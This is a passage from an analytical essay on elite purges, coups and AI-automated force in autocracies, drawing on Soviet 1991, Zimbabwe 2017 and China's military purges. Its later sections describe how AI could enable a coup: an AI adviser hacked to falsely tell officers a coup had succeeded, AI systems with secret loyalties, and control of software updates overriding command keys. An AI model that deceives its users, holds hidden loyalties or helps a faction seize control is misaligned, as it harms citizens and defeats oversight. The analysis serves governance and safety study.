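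After a complete leak, everyone else would know they are safe, so the 36 would struggle to find allies. A rumour could be worse for the ruler. If gossip narrows the list to 60 names, each of the 60 faces a 60 percent chance of removal and has 59 colleagues in the same position. That risk is high enough to justify a coup attempt at the original odds of success, but not if monitoring has halved those odds. The system therefore protects the ruler only if it hampers plotters more than it frightens people into plotting.

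### Why the ruler's promises fail

Officials would have little reason to believe a ruler who tried to calm them by promising to act only on proof of a plot. Once the software has flagged a general, removing him may serve the ruler's interests even if the general is probably loyal, and no court can hold the ruler to his word. The general cannot convincingly promise to stay loyal either, because being under suspicion gives him a motive to plot. Even if the ruler leaves him alone this year, he can keep the software's report and use it next year, after moving the general to a post without troops.

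Officials believe such promises when they can punish a ruler who breaks them. After Khrushchev's fall, the Soviet leadership agreed that nobody should again use appointments to build up overwhelming personal power. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar 2026) reports that under Brezhnev, 59 of the 62 regional party chiefs whom Moscow replaced between 1965 and 1976 moved to other jobs, many of them desirable ones in the capital. Soviet leaders could rely on this bargain partly because they had removed one ruler and could remove another. A monitoring system that stopped senior officials from meeting privately would protect the ruler from them, but it would also take away their means of enforcing the bargain.

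The most dangerous time may be before the system works. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, models an elite that compares its chance of a successful coup now, *s*₁, with its chance later, *s*₂. A purge of size *c* reduces the later chance to *s*₂/(1 + *c*). The elite tolerates the purge as long as

*s*₂/(1 + *c*) ≥ *s*₁.

If a coup by the elite has a 10 percent chance of success today and that chance would otherwise recover to 30 percent, the ruler can purge until the later chance is also 10 percent, and the elite will still wait. But an elite whose chance is 30 percent today and about to fall to 10 percent will strike at once, even without a purge, because it knows the ruler will take advantage of its weakness later. The ruler could try to buy the elite off, but a large and rapid shift in power can make any offer he can afford too small. Officials who expect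 a surveillance system to be running next year also face a falling chance of success. They may prefer to resist the system, as Chinese county officials resisted Zero Trust, but if that fails, a coup is their remaining option.

### The speed and secrecy of arrest

Dismissing an officer does not immediately remove his power. Sudduth models removed officers as keeping their influence until their successors have established control. In Pakistan in 1999, for example, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad, which should have been the safest moment. Officers refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had occupied the main state buildings and arrested both Sharif and the new chief.

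| Case | What the ruler did | Time before the coup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola, 1976–77 | Dismissed the interior minister, Nito Alves, but left him in the party's top ranks | Six months | Failed after Cuban troops intervened |
| Pakistan, 1999 | Dismissed the army chief | Hours | Succeeded |
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | Dismissed the vice-president, an ally of the army commander | About a week | Succeeded |
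| Niger, 2023 | Decided in cabinet to dismiss the head of the presidential guard | Two days | Succeeded |

Angola is the only single-party state in the table; Pakistan and Niger had elected governments. The table also includes only dismissals that led to coup attempts, so it cannot show how often dismissals provoke coups. The cases do show how quickly an officer with loyal troops can launch a coup, and how much time some rulers have given people who did not directly command any troops. According to Baturo and Olar, Alves spent his six months coordinating with others who expected to be dismissed too.

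Scholars disagree about how much secrecy matters. In Svolik's theory, rulers succeed in weakening their colleagues when the colleagues do not notice. Sudduth objects that rulers often purge publicly because they want everyone to see who has lost. Kim Jong-un had his uncle removed in front of a party meeting, and Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues. But both rulers kept the important secret, the timing, and a public arrest can terrify the audience even if the victim had no warning.

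A purge, like a plot, needs secrecy, and each person who knows about it adds to the risk of a leak. If ten people must help prepare an arrest and each has a 5 percent chance of tipping off the target, a leak is 40 percent likely. If software gathers the information and only three people need to know, the risk falls to 14 percent. With monitoring, the police can also locate every target and arrest them all within the same hour. These advantages could matter more to a ruler than any improvement in identifying the guilty.

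However, the people who run the surveillance are often the first to learn of a purge, including one that targets them. Baturo and Olar recount that in 1991 the KGB chairman and the Soviet prime minister found out that Gorbachev was about to replace them, and they joined the August coup. Boris Yeltsin later said that the KGB had recorded the conversation in which Gorbachev discussed replacing them.

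### Zimbabwe, November 2017

Robert Mugabe had led Zimbabwe since independence in 1980, with ZANU-PF as the ruling party throughout. Opposition parties could contest elections, so the country was not strictly a single-party autocracy, but the struggle that ended his rule took place inside the party and the army. Mugabe was 93, and one faction wanted his wife, Grace, to have a leading part in the succession. Another supported the vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had close ties to the generals from the independence war.

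On 6 November Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa, who fled the country. The commander of the armed forces, General Constantino Chiwenga, was visiting China. According to later press reports, police planned to arrest him when he landed in Harare, but soldiers prevented it. On 13 November Chiwenga appeared with dozens of senior officers and demanded an end to the purge of party members who had fought for independence. The party accused him of treasonable conduct the next day. That night soldiers took over the state broadcaster and confined Mugabe to his home. A general announced on television that this was not a military takeover and that the army was only pursuing criminals around the president.

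ZANU-PF's central committee removed Mugabe as party leader on 19 November. Two days later he resigned as parliament began to impeach him, and Mnangagwa became president on 24 November.

Chiwenga's position fits the inequality well. When Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa, a politician from the same faction, Chiwenga could see that he was probably next, which raised *p*. But Mugabe left him in command of the army for another week, which kept *s* high. Chiwenga could also expect party officials from his faction to give the coup a lawful ending, so the prize did not depend on governing by force.

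Better surveillance would have done little about this. The rivalry was public, and Chiwenga announced his threat to the press. If the reports about the airport are right, Mugabe's side also knew whom it needed to arrest, but the police could not get past his soldiers. Surveillance might have helped earlier by revealing which officers would follow Chiwenga, so that Mugabe could quietly transfer them before moving against Mnangagwa.

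### Evidence on purges and coup risk

Cross-country studies agree that purges and coups are connected, but they differ on when rulers purge and what happens to those rulers afterwards. The older view is that frightened rulers purge most. Sudduth argues that rulers purge when they can do so safely, and tests this with news reports on all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders dismissed, replaced or demoted officers or security chiefs for political reasons in 320 of the 3,200 leader-years in the data.

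Leaders who had come to power by coup faced an unusually low risk of a successful coup in their first few years, apparently because their victory had shown everyone that enough of the army supported them. They also purged more than other leaders for roughly the first six years, and their victims included people who had helped them take power. Leaders who took office in other ways faced their highest risk at the start and purged least then. Across all leaders, purges were more common and removed higher-ranking officers when the estimated coup risk was below what was normal for the country. That estimate comes from a statistical model that uses factors such as income and military spending, so it may differ from what the ruler and his officers believed at the time.

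Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004, which had 134 coups that removed a leader. The risk of a coup rose with the number of purges, and it was almost seven times higher in countries without an elected legislature. They interpret legislatures as places where rulers can bargain with powerful people. But their purge count comes from *New York Times* reports and includes the jailing or execution of opponents outside the regime. The count also adds little to prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their full model scores 0.849, compared with 0.777 without legislatures and 0.754 without legislatures or purges.

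The broadest evidence comes from Baturo and Olar, who followed the cabinets of 402 autocrats in 109 countries from 1967 to 2020. They separated dismissals, in which an official leaves for good, from reshuffles, in which he moves to another post or returns after a break. As the dismissal rate rises from its lowest to its highest level, the ruler's predicted chance of losing office in a given year rises from 6.5 to 23.5 percent. More reshuffling lowers it from 12 to 4 percent. The median autocrat dismisses about one minister in seven each year, so most rulers differ from each other by much less than these extremes.

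The proposed explanation is close to the inequality. It holds that dismissals show the remaining officials what to expect and give them a reason to coordinate, while reshuffles break up an official's network but leave him something to lose. Putin, who has ruled for a quarter of a century, is the main example. Around seven of his 150 to 170 top officials left each year between 1999 and 2017, mostly through retirement, while about twelve changed jobs. The coup data support the part of the theory about dismissals, which increase the likelihood of an attempt by about 4.5 percentage points. Reshuffles have no clear effect on attempts, so they may help rulers survive for some reason other than preventing coups.

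Baturo and Olar also examined the Politburos of communist states up to 1991, the closest match to a single-party autocracy in this research. Going from the lowest to the highest rate of Politburo dismissals raises the leader's risk of losing office by 40 percentage points. However, the sample has only 34 exits in 442 leader-years, and an exit could be a vote by colleagues rather than a coup. To check whether ordinary turnover explained the result, they ran the same test on deaths in office and found no statistically significant effect. But deaths were rare, and their estimated effect was almost as large as that of dismissals, though far less certain, so the check does little to rule out ordinary turnover as the explanation.

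Reverse causation could explain part of these findings. A ruler who senses a plot may dismiss the people he suspects, and the remaining plotters may then carry it out, so the dismissals would precede the coup without causing it. A leader who is already losing control may also have to dismiss ministers to appease his rivals. Bove and Rivera found that coups did not predict purges, and that purges two or three years earlier still predicted coups, although the result for purges one year earlier was not statistically significant. Baturo and Olar found that a leader's strength did not explain how often he dismissed people, and that dismissals did not predict his death from natural causes. These results make the simplest versions of reverse causation less likely. But neither study could observe hidden plots or officials' fear of arrest, which could produce both the dismissals and the coup.

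If Sudduth is right, there is also a bias in the opposite direction. Rulers who purge only when the elite is weak will seldom suffer for it, so the observed link between purges and coups would understate the danger of purging at a bad moment. In that case the results are compatible, because one concerns the timing of purges and the others concern their consequences. They still conflict over whether it matters that a leader came to power by coup. Baturo and Olar found that this did not significantly affect how leaders managed their cabinets, but it is central to Sudduth's account of military purges. The difference may arise because rulers handle ministers and generals differently.

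The studies agree more closely about failed coups. Baturo and Olar find that dismissals no longer harm a ruler's survival after a failed coup. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, a study of 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, argue that a failed coup gives dictators an opening to concentrate power quickly. An official who attempts a coup early and fails therefore damages his colleagues' chances as well as his own.

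A ruler who has made coups impossible is still not safe from his colleagues. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics*, a summary of research by John Chin and colleagues, reports that elites change their methods as a ruler personalizes power. Where power is still shared, they use insider coups that replace the leader but keep the regime. At intermediate levels of personalization they turn to coups that change the regime itself, and at the highest levels they increasingly resort to assassination, which needs fewer people. AI monitoring that makes recruitment too dangerous could also push plotters toward assassination.

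### China's generals

China has recently put its generals under more pressure than seems wise given any of these averages. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or potentially purged. These included 41 of the 47 officers who held the top rank of general in that period. The removals affected about 52 percent of senior posts. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left one of the six generals the party had named in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. As of late February 2026, nobody had confirmed a coup attempt.

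If a general had known in 2022 that 41 out of 47 would fall, then under the values in the earlier example he should have attempted a coup unless his chance of success was below about 9 percent. His chance may have been that low, but no general knew in 2022 how many would fall. Xi removed the officers in stages over several years, leaving the more powerful ones until later, and most of those who fell late had watched the earlier removals. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, notes that the campaign of 2012 to 2015 mainly hit lower-ranking generals, possibly because Xi did not yet have the political strength to remove their superiors. This is roughly what Sudduth's theory predicts for a leader who came to power without a coup.

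The victims also had little in common. Wuthnow studied the careers of 43 officers purged between 2023 and 2025 and found that 18 had some link to one fallen vice-chairman, He Weidong, but most had no career link to him or to Miao Hua, the other supposed leader of his faction. Wuthnow concludes that Xi mostly wanted to clean up corruption and prepare the army for war, and that fear of a rival explains Zhang's case better than it explains the others. Thomas Christensen, writing in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), calls the corruption charge against Zhang a red herring, because everyone near the top of the army has given, taken or tolerated bribes. Both could be right about different officers. Either way, an officer could not tell from his own loyalty whether he was safe, and those in danger had no existing network through which to find each other.

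According to an argument from 2026, powerful elites also let a ruler pick them off because each hopes that a colleague will stop him. All of them would benefit, but whoever tries bears the risk alone. Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one official could stop the ruler, at a personal loss half as large as the benefit each official would receive. In equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts is 25 percent with two such officials and 46 percent with ten. A coup needs more than one volunteer, so the model exaggerates what a single official can do, but officials still have a reason to wait. That reason is weakest for an official who expects to be purged next, but if the ruler can arrest that person quickly and without warning, only colleagues who would rather wait remain.

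Coup attempts in autocracies since 1946 fit this argument. Military officers attempt fewer coups where the party elite is strong, and party officials attempt fewer where the military is strong. Distrust could equally explain this pattern, if each group fears that the other would side with the ruler. It is harder for distrust to explain why party officials become more likely to attempt a coup as armies mechanise. Armies that rely more on armoured vehicles than on infantry find it harder to stage one. If monitoring or automation prevented generals from staging coups, civilian leaders could no longer wait for them to act.

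## Automated force and the soldiers who can refuse

A general who decides to strike before the ruler purges him needs soldiers who will follow him, and a ruler who wants the general arrested needs police who will do it. Either order usually passes through several officers, any of whom can refuse it, ask to see it in writing, or carry it out so slowly that it no longer matters. If an order has to pass through ten people and each has a 5 percent chance of letting it drop, it gets through 60 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent if it passes through only three.

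In practice, refusals are correlated, because each officer acts on what he expects the others to do. Soldiers who have obeyed every order for years may therefore all stop obeying in the same week. This happened in August 1991 to the plotters in Moscow, who controlled almost every armed service in the country.

### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet Communist Party had given up its legal monopoly of power in 1990, but its members still ran the army, the police and the KGB. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB chairman, was the main organiser of the August 1991 coup and had put Gorbachev under close surveillance months earlier. He recruited the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, the interior minister, Boris Pugo, the prime minister and the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev. They wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have moved much of the central government's power to the Soviet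 republics.

On 18 August a delegation flew to Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea. At 4:32 p.m. the plotters cut his telephones and his link to the nuclear command system. Eight minutes later the head of the KGB directorate that guarded the president let the delegation in. They told Gorbachev to declare a state of emergency or hand power to Yanayev, and by his own account he refused. KGB border troops then surrounded the house, and two tractors blocked the runway where his aircraft stood. That night Yanayev signed a decree giving himself the president's powers, on the pretext that Gorbachev was ill.

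Isolating the ruler had taken one afternoon and very few people. The plotters also got his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, which the General Staff ordered back to Moscow, but it did not give them command of the weapons. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, wrote in his memoirs that he and the heads of the navy and the rocket forces told Yazov they would not obey a launch order.

The plotters had more difficulty in Moscow, although about 4,000 soldiers drove into the city on 19 August with 350 tanks and 300 armoured personnel carriers. Kryuchkov doubled the pay of all KGB staff, and the plotters ordered 250,000 pairs of handcuffs and 300,000 arrest forms. Yet the KGB arrested almost nobody. Alpha Group, its special forces unit, surrounded Boris Yeltsin's country house but did not stop him leaving for the Russian parliament. The unit's commander later said he had disobeyed an order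 to arrest Yeltsin, although others have questioned his account.

Outside parliament, the chief of staff of a tank battalion declared his loyalty to Yeltsin's government. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank to address the crowd, and the state evening news unexpectedly showed it. He also promised an amnesty to any serviceman who changed sides. Officers loyal to the plot tried to prevent defections by confining soldiers to barracks, which left the plotters with fewer troops to use.

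On 20 August Kryuchkov, Yazov and Pugo decided to storm the building. The plan combined Alpha and a second KGB unit with paratroopers, riot police, interior ministry troops, three tank companies and a helicopter squadron. The defenders were mostly unarmed. Senior officers from the assault force walked among the crowd that day and concluded that an attack would be a massacre. That night, the KGB units did not move. Three civilians died in a clash with an armoured column nearby, and in the morning Yazov ordered the army out of Moscow.

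Alpha's men were used to violence. The unit had stormed the Afghan president's palace in 1979, and in January 1991 it had helped seize the television tower in Vilnius, where more than a dozen civilians died. Gorbachev then denied having ordered the Vilnius operation, so Alpha's officers had good reason to fear that, if the coup failed, whoever gave the order would leave them to take the blame.

### The same coup with automated forces

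The plotters had surveillance, weapons and a decree that looked roughly legal, but they lacked soldiers willing to act for them over about two days. Automated force might have replaced those soldiers, but only if the plotters controlled the machines. The table compares what happened with two hypothetical arrangements.

| Step | August 1991 | Machines obey the ministers | Machines obey only Gorbachev |
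|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the president | The head of his guard let the plotters in | The plotters get in | The plotters have to get past his guard systems |
| Arresting Yeltsin | Alpha surrounded his house but let him leave | Yeltsin probably never reaches parliament | The plotters need human police |
| Holding the streets | Some tank crews changed sides | No defections | Machines stay idle unless Gorbachev can reach them |
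| Storming parliament | The special forces did not move | The assault goes ahead if a minister orders it | The plotters need human troops |

If the machines had obeyed the ministers, as the Soviet army formally did, the coup would probably have succeeded within a day. If they had obeyed only Gorbachev, neither side could have used them once his telephones were cut, though the plotters could still have tried to force an order out of him, as they tried to force him to declare an emergency. A system built to obey "the president" would also have needed a way to judge whether Yanayev's decree was valid. It would be easy to deceive if it accepted any official claim that the ruler was ill, but rejecting all such claims would leave nobody able to command the forces after a real stroke.

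Automation removes the hesitation of the people who carry out an order, but somebody still has to give it, and automation would not have made the plotters more decisive. Yanayev's hands shook so badly at a televised press conference that some viewers thought he was drunk, and the group did not decide to storm parliament until the second day of the emergency. With automated forces, whoever gave the order would find it harder to share the blame with a field commander, which might deter some plotters.

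### Forethought's argument and its assumptions

Forethought makes the fullest case that AI could remove a ruler's need for willing soldiers. It applies the same argument to officials and the wider workforce, because even a dictator needs all of these people, and that need spreads power among them.

The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking for a given amount of computation, and on machines that can do physical work, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such an AI by 2030 if each used about as much computation as a human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person could do 30 days of human thinking in a day.

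In April 2025 Forethought called these capabilities plausible within five to ten years, citing the views of many researchers and industry leaders. The report also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it says robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. The parts of the argument that need only software could therefore come true well before the parts that need a robot army.

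A military whose systems all obey one leader is the route that needs the most machines. Forethought gives several reasons why a state might build one. The head of state can demand it, engineers will find it hard to specify when a weapon should refuse an order of doubtful legality, and a war scare can lead the state to deploy a half-tested system. In one of its scenarios, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. That would be a mistake in a democracy, but it may be deliberate in a party state, where the army already answers to the party's leadership rather than to the courts. A party ruler would then get an obedient force more easily than a president would, and plotters would concentrate on taking over the channel he uses to command it.

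The report also considers exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable AI. Rising costs, secrecy or a government takeover could all concentrate AI in one project, and officials could then restrict its most dangerous abilities to themselves. Such a group could hack into military machines, disabling some and using the rest, or design and build its own weapons. Raising a private army normally takes many people and a long time, so others notice, but automated factories might let a senior official build a drone force under cover of a procurement programme for a personal guard.

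Another of Forethought's scenarios involves no robots. Most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few senior officers with advanced hacking tools break into it and use it to tell all the others at once that a coup has broad support and is already complete. In Singh's account of coups, plotters seize the radio station for this purpose. An AI adviser could work better, since each officer would receive the message privately from a source he normally trusts and might not realise that his colleagues had received it too.

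This scenario seems the most relevant to a party state in the near term, because it leaves the soldiers in place and changes only what they expect of each other. But it requires officers to trust software on a political question that their lives depend on. Officers in Moscow in 1991 could go outside and look at the crowd, and a careful general using such software would at least call a friend to check its output.

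Forethought wrote its proposed safeguards for democracies, and some of them would not appeal to an autocrat. One would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leave any uprising to human troops. Those troops could still refuse orders, which defeated the 1991 coup but can also bring down a ruler. China's party, which sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, therefore has little reason to accept this safeguard. Another would give each junior officer control of only a small group of machines, so that a general still has to work through many subordinates.

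A third safeguard, a remote off-switch controlled by humans, could protect a state against malfunctioning or disloyal machines. But it would also be a valuable target in a coup, because whoever controlled it could turn off the loyal machines and win with a few hundred men.

### How fewer people help both rulers and plotters

Automation reduces the number of people a ruler needs to put down a coup and the number plotters need to carry one out. It first helps plotters by making secrecy easier, since a small plot under strict monitoring can be more likely to stay hidden than a large one under loose monitoring. If plotters approach 4 people, each with a 20 percent risk of exposing the plot, the chance of staying hidden is 41 percent, compared with 36 percent if they approach 20 people at a 5 percent risk each.

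A plot that requires approaching *n* people, each with a risk *d* of exposing it, is as likely to stay hidden as one that requires approaching *m* people at risk *e* when (1 − *d*)ⁿ = (1 − *e*)ᵐ. If tighter monitoring raises the risk from 5 to 20 percent, *m* is about 0.23*n*. The ruler is therefore worse off, despite the tighter monitoring, if automation removes more than about 77 percent of the people a plot would otherwise need.

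| People the plotters must approach | 5% risk each | 20% risk each | 40% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% hidden | 1% hidden | Almost never |
| 10 | 60% hidden | 11% hidden | 1% hidden |
| 4 | 81% hidden | 41% hidden | 13% hidden |

The last column matters because a small group is easier to watch. If only 50 people have enough access to take over the machines, the security service can assign a team to each of them, and the risk per approach may well exceed 20 percent. If plotters must recruit 4 people, the ruler is better off than before once that risk passes about 23 percent. But the 50 probably work together every day and have innocent reasons to discuss how the system could fail, so unlike Ghana's generals, they would not need to find a pretext to meet.

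An order is also more likely to be carried out if it passes through fewer people. Suppose the plot with 20 recruits relies on an order that passes through ten people, while the plot with 4 recruits relies on one that passes through three. If each person again has a 5 percent chance of failing to act on the order, the larger plot has about a 21 percent chance of both staying hidden and having its order carried out, and the smaller plot has about a 35 percent chance. The same reduction from ten people to three raises the chance that a ruler's order to arrest a plotter is carried out from 60 to 86 percent.

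Once soldiers no longer decide whether a coup succeeds, a provincial party secretary or an infantry general loses most of his power to threaten the ruler. The defence minister, the head of the guard and the officials who run the command systems gain power. Automation therefore makes the ruler safer from most of the elite but more exposed to the few who can reach the controls. Whether his total risk falls depends on how well he can watch those few and on what checks an order must pass before the machines carry it out.

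Automating the army may favour plotters at first. The August 1991 coup lasted less than three days, from when Gorbachev's telephones went dead to when the army withdrew. Machines can run for that long without much help from mechanics, armourers or fuel crews, so these workers could do little to stop a coup by refusing to work. A ruler who wanted to do without people altogether would need the machines to work everywhere for years, whereas plotters might need them only in the capital for a few days. A partly automated army could therefore be enough to stage a coup long before it could replace the people the ruler depends on. But a ruler who controls that army can use it just as quickly to crush a revolt.

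### The last-mile problem

Someone still has to arrest the plotters whom surveillance finds. Lian calls this the "last-mile problem" and expects it to cause autocrats difficulties they have not foreseen. The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup had the same problem. Kryuchkov had Gorbachev under surveillance and commandos outside Yeltsin's house, but he still could not get Yeltsin arrested. The need for people to carry out arrests therefore protects rulers as well as plotters.

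*Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* predicts that autocrats will use surveillance on uncooperative civil servants, and they could use it on their enforcers too. This works when refusals are scattered. If 2 officers in 100 ignore an order, everyone knows the other 98 can arrest them. But if 60 ignore it, the ruler may be able to identify them all and still have nobody to arrest them. Monitoring might even make mass refusal more sudden, because officers who know they are being recorded will hide their doubts until they think most of their colleagues are about to refuse too.

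Gunitsky distinguishes monitoring subordinates from replacing them, calling these agency alignment "via monitoring" and "via substitution" in academic work. Monitoring changes the incentives of subordinates who can still refuse an order, so only substitution, which removes them, ends a ruler's dependence on their obedience. The most ambitious plan Gunitsky cites, announced in 2026 by the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, would hand half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years. That work is mainly office work, and replacing clerks makes leaks and foot-dragging rarer but does not give a ruler the force needed to arrest a general.

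Gunitsky himself objects that replacing soldiers with automated systems leaves the ruler dependent on a few engineers. He expects this dependence to last for the foreseeable future, although one prominent AI researcher told him the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

As machines need fewer operators, these objections weaken at different rates. The last-mile problem shrinks fastest. If one person can supervise 50 armed drones, a force of 500 drones needs only ten willing operators, and a ruler can choose, pay and watch ten people far more easily than a battalion. The need for repair crews lasts longer, but it constrains a long reign more than a short coup. The dependence on engineers may grow before it shrinks, because having fewer engineers makes each one harder to replace.

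Arrests will also take longer to automate than killings. A drone can kill a minister or block a road, but a person still has to arrest the minister, search his office or make him sign a resignation. The 1991 plotters wanted Gorbachev alive and wanted him to sign a decree. Partial automation may therefore push both rulers and plotters towards assassination, a shift that Chin and colleagues already observe in highly personalized autocracies.

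### Automation in China's armed forces

China's military is trying out AI for many tasks, but the published evidence is mostly about tools that help commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes a study by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. None of these uses would let Xi or a general arrest the other without soldiers.

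Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, examined what the army publishes about this technology. He collected more than 145,000 articles from the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, published between January 2018 and June 2026. He used Chinese keywords to narrow these to about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. He then searched the full text for combinations of phrases, and counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander.

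| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, "intelligentization" or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirming the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

The newspaper presents AI as an assistant that sorts information and drafts options. It mainly argues that only a person can bear responsibility for war. By Lim's count, articles that justify human command on operational grounds outnumber those that appeal to party control by more than 20 to one.

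The growth is less striking because articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the share of them that insisted on human authority can have risen only slightly. Keyword counts also cannot distinguish a serious argument from a stock phrase. As Lim stresses, nothing appears in the *PLA Daily* without official approval, so the counts show what the institution is prepared to say, not what officers privately think. They also don't measure how many machines the army has or how freely those machines can act.

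The official line still matters for coups, because keeping a person at the end of every chain of command means that someone can refuse an order. The same doctrine protects the standing of the officer corps, and Lim notes that arguments about battlefield responsibility can serve this purpose without any mention of politics. Generals have an obvious interest in telling the ruler that he needs them.

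Lim thinks the automation drive and the purges described earlier both reflect Xi's doubts about his commanders. In his account, Xi removes the ones he distrusts and hopes that machines will make up for what the army loses. Bresnick and his co-authors similarly suggest that China's leaders may want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. As of August 2026, the post of chief of the joint staff was empty for the first time since the Cultural Revolution, and by one estimate barely a fifth of the army's key leadership positions had permanent holders.

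The evidence for this motive is indirect. In 2018, well before the recent wave of purges, the *PLA Daily* published nearly a thousand articles that mentioned AI. Competition with the United States could also explain the purchases on its own. Xi's distrust may have made the technology more attractive to him, but neither the newspaper counts nor the procurement requests can show that.

Lim also doubts that the substitution would work, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear. Those reports then become data for the systems meant to replace the officers' judgement. In new disciplinary rules in late 2025, the Central Military Commission itself warned units against "false war-preparedness" and made-up training results. About 340 *PLA Daily* articles connect AI with data quality, but Lim found none that connects bad military data with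 fear of a purge. He acknowledges that officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

This weakness affects some systems much more than others. A program that advises Xi on which units are ready for war depends heavily on reports from frightened officers. A targeting system relies mainly on sensor data, so false reports do it less harm. Purges could therefore make the software meant to replace generals unreliable without doing much harm to the software that might one day replace soldiers.

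Xi could fill the vacancies on the Central Military Commission at a single meeting of the Central Committee. Lim suggests that he either accepts the damage to readiness as the price of loyalty, or regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial because operational authority now runs through him and his personal staff. If the second explanation is right, China is already reducing the number of people between the ruler and his forces without automation. The aides who pass on his orders would then matter more than most generals, and they would matter even more if those orders went to machines.

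## Keys and command authentication for automated forces

A soldier who receives a strange order can recognise the caller's voice, ring headquarters or ask for a reason. A machine has to rely on proof attached to the order. Passwords and voices are poor proof, because anyone who overhears a password can use it and software can now imitate a voice. Engineers normally use digital signatures instead.

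A commander signs orders with a secret number, called a private key, and every machine under him stores a matching public key. His device combines the private key with the text of an order to produce a signature that fits only that text. If someone changes "guard the ministry" to "enter the ministry", the signature no longer fits, and the public key does not help anyone make a new one. Orders can also carry a serial number and an expiry time, so nobody can record a valid order and send it again next week. The private key is an authorization key, a secret the system requires before it treats an order as valid.

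One key is not enough for a whole state, so most such systems have a root key, whose holder signs certificates for other people's keys. A certificate might authorize the garrison commander to use his key to direct 200 patrol robots in two districts of the capital until the end of the month. When the commander sends an order, each robot checks his signature, then his certificate, then the root signature on the certificate.

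The holder of the root key can also revoke a commander's certificate. Pakistan's prime minister could not get rid of his army chief in 1999 because officers kept obeying the man he had dismissed. Robots would stop obeying a dismissed commander as soon as the revocation reached them, which would spare a ruler the most dangerous hours of a purge. A faction with the root key could also revoke the certificates of every commander loyal to the ruler.

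A revocation notice cannot reach a machine that is out of contact, so engineers often make certificates expire quickly. If certificates last one day, a dismissed general loses control of his robots within a day even if no notice gets through. But loyal generals also lose control of theirs if plotters cut the ruler's communications for a day.

### The power to change the check

Each machine stores the root public key as a number in its memory, and software checks signatures against that number. Anyone who can install new software can replace the number or change the rule for what counts as a valid order. The machines would then stop accepting the ruler's signature, even though he still had his private key and nobody had stolen or copied it. Whoever controls updates therefore has more power over the machines than whoever holds the root key.

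Machines usually accept an update only if it carries its own valid signature, so a ruler could keep the update key himself. But he couldn't read the code he was approving and would have to trust the engineers who wrote it. He could instead have the root key built into the hardware, which would stop a faction with access to the update service from changing it. After the ruler's death, though, nobody could replace the key without rebuilding the machines. A third option is to make every machine announce an update three days before installing it, which would give the ruler and several agencies time to object. But urgent repairs can't wait three days, and whoever could declare a repair urgent would have much of the power that the delay was meant to limit.

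Machines that run on AI have another weak point, because their training also affects which orders they carry out. An AI system with a secret loyalty could correctly verify the ruler's signature and still disobey his order. Forethought recommends that AI developers protect their systems against tampering even by their own senior executives. The equivalent for a party state would be protecting its systems against tampering by the minister in charge of the programme.

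### Nuclear command as a precedent

Party states do not publish how their drones or police systems check orders. The best public record of the problem comes from governments' decades of work on controlling nuclear weapons. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* attributes the standard statement of the difficulty to the political scientist Peter Feaver. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to work otherwise. The two goals of this always/never dilemma conflict because a lock that stops a rogue colonel will also stop a loyal one whose code has not arrived.

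Around 1960, some American nuclear bombs in Europe sat on allied aircraft with a single American sentry beside them. The United States responded by developing the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. According to War on the Rocks, the lock is meant to keep warheads safe in transit and storage. With such a lock, having a bomb no longer means being able to use it. France had no such lock when French generals in Algeria rebelled in April 1961. It exploded a nuclear test device in the Sahara during the revolt, by some accounts to keep it out of the rebels' hands.

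The American nuclear launch procedure separates the right to give the order from the ability to carry it out. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the president carries a card with a code that only proves who he is, not the launch codes. A command centre then sends a message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with the codes on a sealed card from a safe.

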